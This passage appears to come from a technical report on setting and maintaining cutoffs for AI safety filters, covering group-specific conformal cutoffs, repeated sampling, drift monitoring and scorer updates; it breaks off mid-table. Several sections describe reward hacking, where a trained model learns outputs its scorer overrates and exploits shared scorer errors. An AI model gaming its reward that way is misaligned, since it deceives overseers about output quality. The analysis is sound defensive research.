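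Being 95% confident in each group's cutoff is also weaker than being 95% confident in all 20 together. If the groups' calibration sets are independent, the chance that all 20 cutoffs meet the limit could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. As with 20 candidate cutoffs in Learn Then Test, 95% confidence in all 20 requires 597 unacceptable outputs per group, or 11,940 in total.

Splitting a fixed set of labels into groups also makes the filter stricter. With all 5,980 outputs in one pool, the order-statistic rule puts the cutoff at about the 47th-highest score, and about 0.8% of new unacceptable outputs pass. With 299 outputs per group, the rule puts each cutoff at the group's highest score, and about 0.3% pass. The filter is stricter because smaller groups leave more uncertainty, and it rejects more good outputs as a result.

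*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compares a single cutoff with separate cutoffs for each group on multiple-choice questions. The system could decline to answer, and at most 10% of its answers in each group were allowed to be wrong. When the mix of groups shifted moderately, a single cutoff broke this limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. With separate cutoffs on a set of school science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of these two models declined every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly.

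Rare groups may have too few examples to set a reliable cutoff. With ten unacceptable outputs from a group, even a filter that blocks all ten could have a false acceptance rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples and arrange the rest in a tree. For example, hard physics questions might be a subgroup of physics questions, which are a subgroup of all questions. If the smallest group has no reliable cutoff, the system uses the cutoff for the next larger group.

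When a question fails the smaller group's cutoff, the system also tries the larger group's. This weakens the protection for small groups, because the proof limits each cutoff's errors only over the questions that cutoff decides. Hard physics questions that pass only the general cutoff are counted with questions from other groups, so the error rate for hard physics as a whole can exceed 10%. A filter meant to protect small groups should use a general cutoff only when a group has none of its own.

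A prompt can belong to more than one group, as a Spanish question about medicine does. Making a separate group for each combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. A simpler rule is to apply the highest cutoff among the prompt's groups. Raising a cutoff can't increase false acceptances, so this rule preserves the limit on them for both Spanish and medical questions. It also blocks more good outputs, especially for prompts that belong to many groups.

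The filter's software will sometimes assign a prompt to the wrong group. Suppose the medical cutoff accepts 1% of unacceptable medical outputs, and the lower cutoff for everyday questions accepts 40% of them. If 5% of these outputs answer prompts that the software files under everyday questions, the false acceptance rate for medicine is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. The developer should use the same software to group the calibration outputs. Each group's limit on the false acceptance rate then holds for the prompts assigned to that group, but not for all the prompts that truly belong there. Users might also learn to word a medical question so that the software applies the lower cutoff.

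### Predicting the cutoff from the prompt

A developer can also fit a formula that predicts a suitable cutoff from the prompt's features, instead of sorting prompts into groups. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) developed such a method, called Conditional Factuality Control, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. It draws several answers to a prompt and accepts those that pass the prompt's own cutoff. It is designed to accept at least one correct answer for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The paper's scores run from 0 (best) to 1, so the description below subtracts them from 1 to make higher scores better.

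First, for each calibration prompt, the developer draws several answers, scores them, checks which are correct, and records S, the highest score of any correct answer. If the correct answers score 0.8 and 0.6 and a wrong one scores 0.9, S is 0.8. The cutoff must then be 0.8 or lower to let a correct answer through.

The developer then chooses features that indicate how difficult a prompt is. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues used T, which is 1 minus the mean score of the first five answers. The cutoff is a quadratic function of it:

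τ(x) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂T².

Quantile regression sets the three coefficients. Ordinary regression would fit the cutoff to the average S at each level of difficulty, which would block every correct answer on about half the prompts. Quantile regression avoids this by penalising the two kinds of error differently. For a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9u for a cutoff that is too high by u and 0.1u for one that is too low by u. With a constant cutoff, the total penalty is lowest when the cutoff is too high for 10% of the prompts, because a small change in the cutoff then changes the two kinds of penalty by equal and opposite amounts. With features, the cutoff can also change with difficulty as S does.

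Fitting the formula to the calibration prompts alone would make it slightly too optimistic about new ones. The method therefore adds the new prompt to the data with a trial value for its unknown S, fits the formula to the combined data, and checks whether the trial value passes the resulting cutoff. The lowest trial value that passes becomes the prompt's cutoff. This correction serves the same purpose as the "+1" in the conformal rule, and the software doesn't have to refit the formula for every trial value.

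The features determine what the guarantee covers. If the only feature is a constant, the method reduces to a single conformal cutoff. If each feature records membership of one group, the 90% target holds for every group, including overlapping ones. If the features are T and T², it holds for averages over prompts weighted by any non-negative quadratic function of T. Such a weighting can emphasise hard prompts but can't isolate one exact level of difficulty.

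Ye and colleagues divided prompts into groups and compared three rules by each rule's worst group, the one where the accepted answers least often included a correct one. The table's last column shows a more cautious version of their method that aims slightly above the target.

| Data | Target | Single cutoff | Predicted cutoff, no correction | Conditional Factuality Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
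| Simulated prompts | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 70% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

The single cutoff came within 1.5 points of its target over all prompts in each test, so its failures on the worst group did not show in the overall rate. Most of the improvement came from letting the cutoff depend on the prompt. The conformal correction added nearly 5 points in the simulation but less than 1 point on the real datasets. Ye and colleagues report the feature choices with the best trade-offs they found, so the gains may be smaller with features chosen in advance.

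On GSM8K, the single cutoff accepted an average of 4.7 answers out of 5, so it hardly filtered anything. The top-scoring answer alone was correct on 96.4% of prompts overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The cautious version's certificate covers only the average over all prompts. In the simulations, Ye and colleagues set its permitted chance of failure to 0.90, so it is guaranteed only at least a 10% chance of holding.

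Conditional Factuality Control would need a different target to work as a safety filter. It lowers the cutoff on hard prompts so that a correct answer passes, which may also let more wrong answers pass. To limit false acceptances to 1%, the developer would instead record the scores of unacceptable outputs and fit their 99th percentile. The fitting would penalize a score above the cutoff by 0.99 per point and a score below it by 0.01 per point. The cutoff would then be higher on prompts where unacceptable outputs score high, which may be the same prompts where the original method lowers it. Ye and colleagues did not test this version.

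### Calibrating the score on many groups

Another approach corrects the scores and keeps the same cutoff. A score is multicalibrated if it is a correct probability within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. For example, if the groups are medical, Spanish and long outputs, then 95% of the outputs with a score of 0.95 are acceptable in each group. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies this idea to language model outputs, along with a conformal counterpart that makes an error limit hold in every group.

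Developers usually multicalibrate a score by repeatedly finding a group and score level where the score differs from the fraction of outputs that are acceptable, then correcting it. Suppose only 85% of the Spanish outputs with a score of 0.95 are acceptable. The developer lowers those scores to 0.85 and searches again, since the change may have made the scores less accurate for the medical group. If these Spanish outputs make up 2% of the data, the correction reduces the mean squared error by 0.02 × 0.1², or 0.0002. Every correction reduces this error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends if the developer ignores very small differences. The developer still needs enough labels at each score level in each group to tell real differences from chance.

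False acceptance rates can differ between groups even when the score is multicalibrated. Suppose the cutoff is 0.95. In one group, every output has a 99% chance of being acceptable, so the filter accepts them all, including the unacceptable ones, and its false acceptance rate is 100%. In another group, half the outputs have a 99% chance and half have a 1% chance. The filter accepts only the first half, and 1% of the group's unacceptable outputs get through. In both groups, 1% of the outputs users receive are bad. A developer who required a 1% false acceptance rate in both groups would block nearly all of the first group's outputs, though they are as good as those the second group receives. When a bad output does the same harm in every group, it makes more sense to require the same probability of every output. A fixed limit on the false acceptance rate suits cases where most of a group's outputs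 may come from people trying to get something dangerous through.

### Correcting the scores or moving the cutoff

For any fixed set of cutoffs, correcting the scores gives the same decisions as using several cutoffs. If group g has the cutoff τ_g, then

r(x,y) > τ_g exactly when r(x,y) − τ_g > 0.

Suppose the cutoff is 3.1 for medicine and 0.4 for cooking. An output that scores 2.0 fails as medical advice but passes as a recipe. Subtracting each group's cutoff gives −1.1 and 1.6, so a single cutoff of 0 leads to the same decisions. After any correction that preserves the order within each group, such as turning scores into probabilities, a single cutoff is still equivalent to a separate raw-score cutoff for each group, because each corrected value corresponds to one raw score in that group. If the correction subtracts a reference response's score to remove C(x), a single cutoff is equivalent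 to a separate raw-score cutoff for each prompt.

The two designs can differ when the developer changes the standard. Moving a cutoff on the shifted scores from 0 to 1 raises every group's cutoff by one point, which may halve the errors in one group and barely affect another. If the corrected scores are calibrated probabilities, raising the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.97 sets the same new standard for all groups.

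A single cutoff on the raw scores is simple, which is a good reason to keep it. An auditor has one number to check, nobody has to decide whether a prompt counts as medicine or cooking, and all the labels contribute to one estimate. The argument that it holds everyone to one standard is weaker, because a raw score of 2.0 may mean different things on different prompts. Publishing a single cutoff for corrected scores only moves the group differences into the correction. An auditor then has to check the correction too, and estimating it takes as many labels as estimating separate cutoffs would.

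A well-calibrated score may also make elaborate rules unnecessary. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of identity photograph checks, a calibrated classifier with one adjustable cutoff matched or slightly outperformed conformal methods. Those methods treated classes of photograph separately, not kinds of prompt, so the result provides little evidence about prompts.

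Using several cutoffs is justified when mistakes do much more harm in one group, as Anthropic judged for biology, or when a test shows a large gap between groups. Finding such a gap takes far fewer labels than guaranteeing a limit on the false acceptance rate. If the true false acceptance rate for legal questions is 8.2%, the chance that none of 50 unacceptable legal outputs gets through is only 1.4%. A developer can therefore check 20 groups with 50 unacceptable outputs each, or 1,000 in total, and collect the full 299 only for the groups that need their own cutoff, using new outputs for the final calibration.

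## How repeated sampling and training weaken a cutoff

A cutoff chosen from single outputs limits the chance that one unacceptable output passes, but best-of-N gives the filter N chances to make a mistake. Suppose every output to a prompt is unacceptable and each has a 1% chance of passing. With 32 independent draws, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%.

If any output passes the cutoff, the highest-scoring one does too, so best-of-32 sends a bad answer to this prompt 27.5% of the time. To keep that rate to 1%, the chance that any one draw is a bad answer that passes must be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/32), or about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that a cutoff is that strict, it must be tested on about 9,500 unacceptable outputs, 32 times as many as for a 1% limit.

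The highest of many scores is usually too high, because selection favours outputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose all the outputs to a prompt deserve a score of −2 and the scorer adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single output exceeds a cutoff of 0 only 2.3% of the time. The highest-scoring of 32 outputs has an average score of about 0.07 and exceeds the cutoff 52% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

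### Redrawing until an output passes

A system that redraws until a draft passes has the same problem. With no limit on draws, it eventually answers every prompt. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are ordinary, and 20% of the model's drafts for them are unacceptable. The other 100 are too hard for the model, so all its drafts for them are unacceptable. The filter accepts 1% of unacceptable drafts and 80% of acceptable ones on both kinds of prompt.

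| Draws allowed | Good answers sent | Bad answers sent | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 882 | 7 | 0.8% |
| 32 | 897 | 30 | 3.3% |
| No limit | 897 | 103 | 10.3% |

On the ordinary prompts, 0.3% of the answers sent are bad no matter how many draws the system makes, because the draws are independent. The increase comes from the hard prompts, which usually go unanswered after one draw. Raising the limit from 4 draws to 32 adds about 15 good answers and more than 20 bad ones. The Redwood team weighted its test prompts to correct for this effect.

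Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how repeated sampling weakens a filter on programming tasks. Their system sampled programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and they checked the accepted programs with a much larger set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving tasks where a wrong program was more likely to pass.

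Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program 1 point and subtracted up to 8 points for each wrong one that the system accepted. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even with computing treated as free. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to attempt the task at all. The models are old, and the researchers could not explain why the increase was much steeper for some than for others. The basic tests returned only "pass" or "fail", so the problem doesn't depend on a learned score.

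### Rho and Lee's adjusted cutoff

Rho and Lee studied how the cutoff should change with N, using a scorer trained with an outside option, so a score of 0 marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. They trained a 270-million-parameter language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and trained the scorer on 10,000 choices by simulated raters. They tested best-of-N using 1,000 review openings as prompts.

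With a cutoff of 0, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, while the mean true quality of the selected outputs improved. Extra draws help on most prompts, but Rho and Lee argue that they increase false acceptances on prompts where the model rarely writes anything acceptable, because most of the additional candidates are bad. The increase need not continue indefinitely. If 5% of the outputs to a prompt are acceptable, 32 draws have an 81% chance of including at least one, which the scorer may then select.

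The adjusted cutoff follows from the distribution of the highest score. Let F(t) be the share of outputs to hard prompts that score t or lower. If the draws are independent, all N of them score t or lower with probability F(t)^N. Rho and Lee choose the cutoff τ_N so that the best of N draws is as likely to be blocked as a single draw is at a cutoff of 0:

F(τ_N)^N = F(0), so τ_N = F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)).

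They also require τ_N to be at least 0. In their data, τ_N rose from 0.260 at N = 4 to 0.599 at N = 16 and 0.748 at N = 32, on a task where true quality ranged from −1 to 1.

The tested system drew 16 outputs and stopped if the best one scored above 0.599. Otherwise it drew 16 more and applied the cutoff of 0.748 to the best of all 32. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, and mean true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But false rejections rose from 74 to 548, or from about 5% to 34% of the acceptable outputs. The system therefore made about three additional false rejections for each false acceptance it prevented. The means presumably include blocked outputs, since excluding the weaker ones should have raised the mean. The paper reports 1,000 test prompts but its counts add up to 2,000, so the counts are better read as proportions.

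The equation controls how often the filter accepts any output on a hard prompt, but not the share of accepted outputs that are bad. F contains only the scorer's scores and no labels. The scorer's ratings also determine which prompts count as hard. Rho and Lee drew 150 outputs for each of 500 prompts and kept the prompts where a statistical test indicated that fewer than 5% of outputs would score above 0. At their significance level of 1%, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of its 150 outputs scores above 0. If all of a prompt's outputs are bad but the scorer wrongly puts several above 0, the prompt is left out of the calibration data, even though such prompts are the most likely to cause false acceptances.

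The selection rule also makes the cutoff depend on very few scores. F(0) is at least 149/150, so at most about one in 4,800 of the hard-prompt outputs can score above τ₃₂. Even if all 500 prompts had been hard, at most about 16 outputs would score above it.

Checking more than once weakens the limit further. The equation assumes a single check after N draws, but the tested system checked after 16 draws and again after 32. If draws are independent, the system's chance of accepting something on a hard prompt is 1 − F(0)^1.5, about one and a half times the intended value. With eight checks, one after every four draws, this chance would be about 2.7 times the intended value.

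The test is good evidence that false acceptances can rise with N and that a stricter cutoff can reverse the rise. But it covers one simple property and relies on simulated raters. A developer would have to re-estimate the cutoffs and how many false rejections they cause for any other system.

### When a higher cutoff does not help

Raising the cutoff works only if higher-scoring outputs are better all the way to the top of the scale. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of a prompt's scores. At N = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%, so scoring errors there can make the selected outputs much worse with little effect on the scorer's average accuracy.

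Whether the highest-scoring outputs are good depends on how common very large scoring errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large for good and bad outputs, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is still a sign of quality, and drawing more outputs keeps improving the top-scoring one. If the error distribution has heavy tails, an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. The top-scoring output from a very large number of draws is then no better on average than a random output. It can be worse than random if the scorer makes larger errors on bad outputs than on good ones.

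Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 labelled answers per prompt, to see how often this happens. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers contained a larger share of correct ones than the whole set. The six exceptions were all in programming. With the reward model Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less likely to be correct than a program picked at random. A filter that kept only the highest scores would probably have had the same problem, and raising its cutoff could have made the problem worse.

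The spread of the scores did not predict these failures, so a developer needs labels to find them. Gui and colleagues compare the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring answers with the share among all answers, and sample fewer answers per prompt (a smaller N) if the highest-scoring group does worse. A test with 32 answers per prompt can't show that sampling 500 would be safe.

### Training a model against the scorer

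Drawing more outputs for a prompt and selecting among them by score doesn't change what a given score means. If 90% of the outputs that score 3 are acceptable, then 90% of the selected outputs that score 3 are acceptable too, because the selection depends only on the score. Training a language model to raise its score can change what a score means. The model may learn to produce text that the scorer overrates, so that only half of the outputs that score 3 are acceptable. A cutoff can then fail even if the score was a well-calibrated probability before training.

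The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised outputs against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The relationship between the two scores was similar for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Penalising the trained model for moving away from the original did not measurably improve its gold score at a given distance from the original. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes, the study also found that larger proxies and more training data helped.

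*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern with a newer kind of scorer. A model trained on medical questions received rewards based on written criteria. Its score on an independent test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Written criteria give a score an absolute meaning, including a zero, that comparisons lack, but this did not prevent the problem. The independent test used different and harder questions, which explains some of the gap but not why the test score fell.

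*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a larger divergence for a scorer that reasons before it judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the trained model's Elo rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under that scorer but fell from 803 to 502 under a reference judge. By the usual Elo formula, the later version would win 72% of comparisons with the earlier one under the scorer, but only 15% under the reference judge. The reference judge was also an AI model, so these figures don't measure human preferences.

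A fixed cutoff would have passed more and more outputs as scores rose during these runs. A developer who saw only the scores and the acceptance rate would have concluded that the model was improving.

### Calibrating the system as deployed

For best-of-N, the simplest remedy is to calibrate on selected outputs. The developer draws 32 outputs for each calibration prompt and labels only the highest-scoring one. With 299 unacceptable selected outputs from independently drawn prompts, the order-statistic rule gives a 1% limit with 95% confidence. This requires far fewer labels than finding 9,500 unacceptable single outputs, but more computing.

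Redrawing makes the cutoff harder to calibrate, because the cutoff determines which output the system sends. Suppose the first draft is good and scores 2, and the next is bad and scores 3. With a cutoff of 1, the system sends the good draft, but with a cutoff of 2.5 it rejects that draft and sends the bad one. Since raising the cutoff can turn a success into a failure, the simple rank argument no longer applies. The developer can save the drafts in order, work out which one the system would have sent at each candidate cutoff, and use Learn Then Test on the labelled results.

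The calibration run has to match the deployed system in other settings too. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how a model ran, such as its numerical precision or sampling randomness. Across 8 language models and 12 configurations, they found that tests using the same settings as calibration could substantially overstate how well a conformal guarantee held after such a change. Their tasks had fixed lists of possible answers, so the effect may differ in size for free text.

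A developer can use one scorer to select outputs or train the model, and a separate one for the filter. If the two scorers' errors are independent, choosing the output that the first scores highest doesn't favour outputs that the second overrates. But scorers trained on similar data share some errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models still exploit misleading features when all the scorers in a group are wrong about them. The second scorer also loses its independence if the system keeps sampling until that scorer accepts an output, or if the developer picks the training run whose outputs it accepts most often.

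Retraining the scorer on the latest model's outputs can repair some of the damage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using small models and a larger reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased, especially when the comparisons from all earlier rounds were kept, but the gains faded after three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Each new scorer started with a randomly initialised final layer, so its scores could be offset from the previous scorer's. The developer therefore can't reuse one round's cutoff in the next, and needs newly labelled outputs from the latest model to set a new one.

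### Conformal methods for a changing model

Some conformal methods try to reuse the old labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the situation they address, in which new inputs depend on the training data but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. A trained language model fits this description if the input is the whole text, including the prompt, and the label records whether the text is acceptable. Training can change how often the model gives a particular answer to a prompt, but it doesn't change how good that answer is.

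Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with labelled outputs from an older model whose error rate is known to be tolerable. For each output, they calculate how many times as likely the new model is to produce it as the old one. An output that is five times as likely counts five times in the estimate of the new model's error rate. The method caps this ratio at β. A very small β nearly reproduces the old model, and a large one leaves the new model almost unchanged. The developer raises β step by step and stops before the estimated error rate, plus an allowance for the unknown next output, exceeds the limit. The system then applies the cap by discarding some outputs at random.

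Simply picking the most heavily trained model that looks safe would favour models whose measured error rates happened to be lower than their true rates. Prinster and colleagues account for this by including the choice of β in the proof. In an experiment on designing artificial sequences, more than 80% of outputs soon broke the constraint without the cap, but with the cap the method kept the rate under control.

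That experiment used a 14-million-parameter model and sequences of 32 symbols. Chatbot answers are much longer, and the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 words, the ratio for the answer is about 17,000, so a few labelled answers could dominate the estimate or force the cap to stay low. The proof also requires the mix of prompts to stay the same and uses exact weights, which the experiments only approximated. The limit it establishes holds on average, with an extra term for how much β depends on any one calibration example. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends the approach to limits that hold with high probability. For a filter on long answers, labelling new outputs after each round of training is still more dependable.

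## How a cutoff drifts and how to reset it

A cutoff that worked when the developer set it can let through many more bad answers a year later, even if nobody has changed it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data the developer used to set the cutoff and the data the filter now receives. The scorer and the definition of an acceptable answer can also change. This section distinguishes five kinds of change because they affect the false acceptance rate a, the false rejection rate f and the base rate b differently.

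| What changes | Effect on a and f | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of prompts | Either can change | Can change |
| Base rate alone | None | Changes |
| Model that writes the outputs | Either can change | Usually changes |
| Scorer | Usually changes both | None |
| Standard of acceptability | Either can change | Changes |

A new mix of prompts changes the average error rates even if the filter treats each kind of prompt as before. In the earlier example, the filter let through 0.2% of unacceptable everyday answers and 8.2% of unacceptable legal answers, and legal answers made up 10% of the unacceptable ones. If their share rises to 30%, the overall false acceptance rate rises from 1% to 2.6%.

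A new language model may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder for the scorer to detect. If the share of answers that are bad falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of those bad answers that pass the cutoff rises from 1% to 4%, twice as many bad answers reach users. Training a model against the scorer is an extreme case of this.

When the standard changes, the filter makes the same decisions as before, but some of them become wrong. In the bank's first 100 drafts, the filter accepted 2 of 20 unacceptable answers and 64 of 80 acceptable ones. Suppose the bank now requires every answer about fees to give a date, and 10 of the 80 acceptable drafts break this rule. The filter accepted 8 of those 10, so it has now accepted 10 of 30 unacceptable drafts. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 33%, while its false rejection rate is still 20%. The old labels can't be used to find the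 new cutoff until somebody checks them against the new rule.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a filter has a = 1% and f = 5%, and the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, perhaps because users ask more of the questions the model gets wrong. Out of a million outputs, the filter accepts the following numbers.

| Base rate | Unacceptable, accepted | Acceptable, accepted | Unacceptable share of accepted |
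|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 940,500 | 0.011% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 855,000 | 0.117% |

Bad answers make up 11 times as large a share of what users receive, although neither error rate has changed. The filter still multiplies the odds of a bad output by a/(1−f), but the odds before filtering have risen from 1:99 to 1:9.

Whether the developer should move the cutoff depends on what they promised. A limit on the false acceptance rate still holds, but a limit on the share of bad answers that users see may not. Restoring the old share would require a/(1−f) to fall to an eleventh of its value. If the score is a log-likelihood ratio, as in the guard model described earlier, a cutoff based on costs rises by log 11, about 2.4.

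The developer can sometimes detect such a change without labels. The share of outputs that the filter blocks is

B = b(1−a) + (1−b)f,

which rises from 5.9% to 14.4% in this example. If a and f haven't changed, the equation gives the new base rate:

b = (B − f)/(1 − a − f) = (0.144 − 0.05)/0.94 = 10%.

But the block rate would also be 14.4% if the base rate had stayed at 1% and the false rejection rate had risen to 13.5%. The filter would then be blocking too many good answers, so the right response would be the opposite. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels.

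### When the scorer changes

A developer who uses another company's scorer may not control when it changes. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free service for detecting harmful content, says that OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that custom policies based on its category scores "may need recalibration over time". The scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the content is more likely to be harmful, so a filter built on them blocks whatever scores above its cutoff. The guide also advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions.

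Using a dated version of a scorer avoids unannounced changes in the scores, but over time it may have to score outputs unlike any in its tests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the evaluations of that version date from its release in September 2024 and don't cover more recent datasets or models.

A developer can check what an update has done by keeping a fixed set of labelled outputs and rescoring it with each new version. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, any change in the scores beyond small numerical noise comes from the scorer. Scoring even 50 outputs every day would reveal most unannounced updates.

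The next step is to compare the order of the scores. In this example, the old cutoff is 2, and two possible updates affect four outputs differently.

| Output | Old score | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 4.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| B, acceptable | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| C, unacceptable | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| D, unacceptable | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Update 1 doubles every score and adds 0.5. Keeping the cutoff at 2 would let C through, but a cutoff of 4.5 gives exactly the old decisions. Any other rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, even a nonlinear one, can be corrected for in the same way, by moving the cutoff to a new score that separates the outputs the old cutoff accepted from those it blocked.

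Update 2 scores C above B, so any cutoff that accepts B also accepts C, and no cutoff can restore the old decisions. The new scorer may have corrected other mistakes, so it isn't necessarily worse, but the developer has to choose a new cutoff from the labels. If the fixed set still resembles current traffic and the new scorer did not train on it, the conformal rule works on the new scores as it did on the old ones.

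The fixed set must contain many outputs near the cutoff, because a change in score rarely alters the decision on an output far from it. The set serves the same purpose as the anchor items that link two pools of ratings. However, it lacks any kind of prompt that first appeared after the developer collected it. A filter can make no errors on a fixed set from 2025 and still let through a type of fraud that began in 2026.

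### Looking for drift in live traffic

Monitoring live outputs can reveal new kinds of prompt, but the result depends on what the developer measures. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on a filter that scores each comment by its estimated probability of being toxic. They set the cutoff to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the old data, then kept it for two tests on new data. One test used later comments from the same collection, and the other used a separate dataset whose hateful comments people had written to be difficult for classifiers.

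| Measure | Later comments | Separate dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Overall text drift (alarm at 0.30) | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 points | Not available |
| Comments the filter flagged | −0.1 points | +16.5 points |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.2 points | +13.1 points |

The measure of overall text drift compares how often short sequences of characters occur in the old and new comments. It stayed below its alarm level in both tests, even though the filter missed more toxic comments. The block rate hardly changed on the later comments, so it didn't help detect the problem there either.

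These results depend partly on the alarm level, which Xin and colleagues describe as an operating choice. An alarm set at 0.05 instead of 0.30 would have gone off in both tests, though it might also have raised many false alarms. The comparison also favours the other measures, because counting missed toxic comments requires labels, which the overall measure doesn't need.

The share of all comments that are toxic and missed equals the false acceptance rate multiplied by the base rate, which is the toxic share of comments. On the separate dataset, this figure rose from about 2.8% to 15.9%. If the cutoff had only just met its target on the old data, the false acceptance rate rose from 15% to 29% and the base rate from about 19% to 55%. The change in base rate would then account for more of the rise than the change in false acceptance rate. On the later comments, the filter still caught 84.5%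 of toxic ones, just short of the 85% target.

Xin and colleagues then retrained a small part of the model on 800 comments, most of them chosen because the model was likely to get them wrong. The retrained filter caught 85% of the toxic comments in the separate dataset, up from 71%. The reported accuracy implies that it also blocked about 71% of the harmless comments, up from about 63%, which few websites would tolerate. The retrained filter used a cutoff chosen on the new data, while the original kept its old one, so the test doesn't show how much a new cutoff alone would have achieved.

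### Estimating errors from inside the classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) monitors the probability that a filter's decision is wrong. It trains small models, called probes, to estimate this probability from the internal state of a safety classifier. One probe handles outputs the classifier passed and another handles those it blocked, because wrongly passing an output and wrongly blocking one are different mistakes. An alarm goes off when the number of probable mistakes in either group stays above its usual level. The method needs labels only to train the probes.

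One experiment simulated drift by leaving ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and then mixing one at a time into ordinary traffic, at a rate that rose from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items. The probe-based monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In the median run, the new category made up 11.5% of incoming items when the alarm came, so roughly 420 of its items had already reached the classifier. The monitor also gave false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without drift. A simpler monitor, which compared only the distribution of the classifier's scores, detected the drift slightly later in all 100 runs and gave no false alarms, so the probes' advantage in detection was small.

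After an alarm, the system retrained the probes on 300 newly labelled items and tested them on another 300. It accepted the repair if neither error rate was more than 5 percentage points higher than before the drift. If the repair failed, the system could label 300 more items and try again, up to four attempts in all. This worked in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels.

That number makes the repairs look more effective than they were. Only 44 of the 79 increased the share of unsafe items caught in the test, and the median change over all 79 was 1.4 points. With 300 test items, the standard error of that share was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. In the one case Sandoval and Topcu examined more closely, a system that had failed the small test passed when tested on 2,820 items.

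The study also tested several new categories in succession. After each repair, the monitor treated the category that had just caused the alarm as normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended when a fourth or fifth category caused no alarm. The system collected no labels in those cases, so nobody could tell whether the new material was doing harm. All the drift in the study was artificial, and the method requires access to the classifier's internal state, which most rented scorers don't provide.

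### A cautious cutoff for unfamiliar inputs

Another possibility is to prepare a stricter cutoff in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that choose one option from a list, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. The system estimates the risk that the choice is wrong and answers only if that risk is below a cutoff. It uses Learn Then Test to certify a cutoff for each known kind of data. It assigns a new input to the kind whose examples are closest to it, and treats the input as unknown if it is unusually far from all of them. Unknown inputs get the stricter of two cutoffs, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two deliberately different datasets. After an alarm, all inputs get this stricter cutoff.

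The target was at most 10% errors among answered inputs. Saeed and colleagues ran 27 tests on each of two models, covering nine kinds of shifted data with three versions of the model. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the target and what share of inputs the model answered.

| Cutoff | Small model, over target | Small model, answered | Larger model, over target | Larger model, answered |
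|---|---|---|---|---|
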